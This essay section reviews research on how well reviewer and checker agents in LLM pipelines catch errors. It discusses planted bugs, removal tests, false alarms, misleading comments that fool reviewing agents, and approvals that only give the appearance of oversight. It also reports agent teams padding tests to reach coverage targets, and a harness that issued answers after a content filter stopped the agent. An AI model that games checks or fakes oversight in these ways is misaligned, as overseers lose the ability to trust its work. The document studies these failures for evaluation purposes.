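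How errors are planted can also make them easy to catch. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, made small changes to correct programs, such as swapping an operator, and used only those that made a program fail its existing tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 98% of these errors by reading the code. But a tester agent with those tests would have caught them all, so the study doesn't show what the reviewer would add to a pipeline that already runs tests.

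Natural errors would avoid these problems, but it is hard to collect enough of them. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested whether a reviewer catches more errors when it sees three planned steps at once instead of one. On 31 natural errors, the catch rate was 9.7 percentage points higher with three steps, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.2 points lower to 25.8 points higher.

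Where a developer plants the error also matters. Changing "30 days" to "20 days" in the refund code tests whether a reviewer compares the code with the specification. To test whether the pipeline can catch the planner's mistake, the developer has to put "order" in the specification and leave the shop's request correct. A company that keeps records of past failures could plant copies of them, which would at least be the kinds of errors that occur naturally.

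### Removing the checker

A removal test compares the finished work with and without the checker, so it measures both the errors the checker fixes and the damage it does. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a well-controlled example. A Gemini model answered 100 olympiad maths problems once and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged those same answers, and whenever a reviewer rejected one, the model revised it once.

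| Reviewer | Answers approved | Approved answers that were wrong | Right answers rejected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 52 |
| The same Gemini model | 41 | 7 (17%) | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72 | 21 (29%) | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 46 (47%) | 0 of 52 | 52 |

The Llama model, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, gave only the appearance of oversight. Of the answers it approved, 47% were wrong, compared with 48% before review. Its reviews doubled the text the system processed and changed no final answers. In one case, it approved an answer of 6 to a problem whose correct answer is 133 and fluently restated the faulty reasoning.

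The Gemini model's approvals of its own answers were the most informative, but gpt-oss-20b's reviews led to more correct final answers, though with only 100 problems the difference between the two could be due to chance. An approval can therefore be informative even if the review does little to improve the work.

Sixteen of gpt-oss-20b's reviews failed because of a usage limit, and the system counted them as approvals. A real gate with the same default would approve work that no agent had finished reviewing.

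Removal tests often have too few tasks to detect a modest effect, and technical failures can distort their results. In *It's Not the Size* (2026), removing the verification stage seemed to raise the success rate from 83.3% to 90.9%. The pipeline solved 20 tasks both with and without the stage, but two runs without it crashed, so the second rate was calculated from 22 tasks instead of 24.

Whether a check appears to help or hurt can depend on which score is used. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks claims in research papers. Removing its check of experimental design raised coverage, but the rate at which the system wrongly marked claims as supported also rose, from 6.8% to 12.7%.

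A model judge may give high scores to work that only looks good. Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025), in *PublicAgent*, removed agents from a data-analysis pipeline and had a judge compare the reports. The judge scored factual consistency by whether a report supported its claims and avoided contradicting itself, so a report based on the wrong data could still score well. In the financial pipeline that Singh and Pawar tested, the reports with the highest quality score had been through a final check that couldn't change anything.

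Removal tests give very different results across systems. Removing the critic in *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) lowered the overall score by 0.5 points, the smallest loss from removing any part. In *Meta-Agent* (2026), a system that designs agent teams, removing verification from the design stage caused the largest loss, 7.1 points. A small loss doesn't necessarily mean the checker did nothing. When Claude reviewed its own contest programs, it fixed three and broke three, leaving the number of working programs unchanged.

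### Giving the checker correct work

A developer can measure a checker's false alarms by giving it work that is known to be right, but such work is hard to find. Kadaboina had three Anthropic models vote on the reference solutions to two standard sets of programming problems. They rejected 5% of the solutions in HumanEval and 42% of those in MBPP. Some of the rejected MBPP solutions turned out to contain real defects that the tests didn't cover, so those rejections were correct.

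One person made those judgements, and the prompt had been tuned on some of the same problems, so it's unclear how much of the gap the defects explain. The defects may also have contributed to the higher false alarm rates that Jin and Chen found on MBPP.

An approval can be informative even when the reviewer's false alarm rate is very high. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 51% of the supposedly correct programs and caught 98% of the planted bugs. At those rates, if 20% of programs were wrong, only 1% of the programs it approved would be wrong. But it would reject 60 of every 100 programs, two thirds of them correct, and people who kept receiving such rejections might start to ignore them.

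### Following a finding into the finished work

A reviewer can be right and still have no effect. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a planner, executor and reviewer with three agents that discussed each answer and had to approve it unanimously. Both teams used the same model on 4,181 competition maths problems.

In the pipeline, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64% in the group. But when a critique was useful, the pipeline changed its next answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% for the group. The pipeline solved 85.2% of the problems and the group 89.2%.

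Yang and colleagues found that requiring the executor to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy, even though a log full of acknowledgements would look like evidence that the review was working. Putting the critique directly into the executor's working material helped somewhat.

Tracing can mislead, because a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one. When the Gemini model reviewed its own answers in Tanveer's study, 23 of its 59 rejections led to a different wrong answer. An unchanged answer can also be the right outcome. The model kept its answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections, and in the other three cases it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Few right answers were spoiled because the writer usually kept them, and a writer that changed its answers more readily would have spoiled more with the same reviewer.

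Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced natural errors through 95 failed runs, using Claude to annotate the logs. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because the sample included only failed runs, and most runs in which a check saved the work would have succeeded.

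The trace should include the actions of the harness, the software around the agents. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Does measuring a checker require a better checker?

Kadaboina argues that evaluating model judges leads to a regress. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires the right answers. Tests supply some of them but miss bugs. Getting better answers requires better tests or a stronger judge, and the stronger judge's accuracy then has to be measured too.

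Planted errors avoid this regress for measuring the catch rate. A person who changes "delivery" to "order" knows the result is wrong without being skilled at finding errors, so a weak programmer can test a strong reviewer this way. But the regress remains for false alarms, as the defects in MBPP show, and for natural errors that nobody has thought to plant. Experience can eventually reveal some of these natural errors, but only after the check has missed them.

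Kadaboina proposes that agents attach records that an outsider can recheck without relying on a model's opinion. For a quotation, a program would confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. This helps catch invented evidence but, like MewDesign's records, it wouldn't expose a wrong rule in the specification. Kadaboina acknowledges that such a record doesn't prove a decision was right.

### Checking as reassurance

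The accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar shift in human institutions in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. Such audits can reassure the public without revealing much about quality. Organisations may produce paperwork for the auditors that has little to do with their daily work, or reshape the work around what the auditors measure. An agent team reshapes its work in much the same way when it keeps adding tests until it reaches a coverage target, whether or not the tests find faults.

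Power argues mostly from interpretation and examples. He didn't measure how often audits catch problems, so the book can't show how often they only reassure. Critics have also complained that he uses "audit" for very different activities.

Some audits work. In an experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. In randomly chosen villages, the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points, based on engineers' independent estimates of what the roads had cost. The villages knew about the audits in advance, so much of the benefit probably came from deterrence. Deterrence would work poorly on a coder agent that doesn't remember earlier jobs, so a reviewer agent's value depends more on the errors it finds.

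### What an approval does to later checks

An uninformative approval can do further harm if it makes the next checker less careful. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent noticed a bug in a program but approved the same faulty line when a comment said the bug had been corrected. They report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

Newer models may be harder to fool. Kadaboina added misleading comments and descriptions to 30 faulty programs, and three recent Anthropic models voting together still caught 96.7% of them, compared with 98.0% normally. But the planted bugs may have been easy to find, and neither study tested reassurance from another reviewer.

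Instructions to trust earlier work have a larger effect. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge agent to accept another agent's output without verification, then planted errors in that output. The system still succeeded on only 6% of the tasks it had previously solved with GPT-5, but on 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, because that judge often did not follow the instruction. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a grader that had to accept an earlier checker's findings as true did worse than a single model judging the proof alone. The grader did better than the single model when it was given the same findings but told to verify them and look for missed errors.

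Agreement among agents may have a similar effect. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely as expected to ignore a tool's result later and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction, though this is only an association.

Some of the clearest evidence about people comes from medicine. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

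The effect on programmers could be smaller, because a reviewer agent's approval of code differs from a suggested rating. A company could measure the effect by hiding the agent's verdict from a random half of its human reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half finds.
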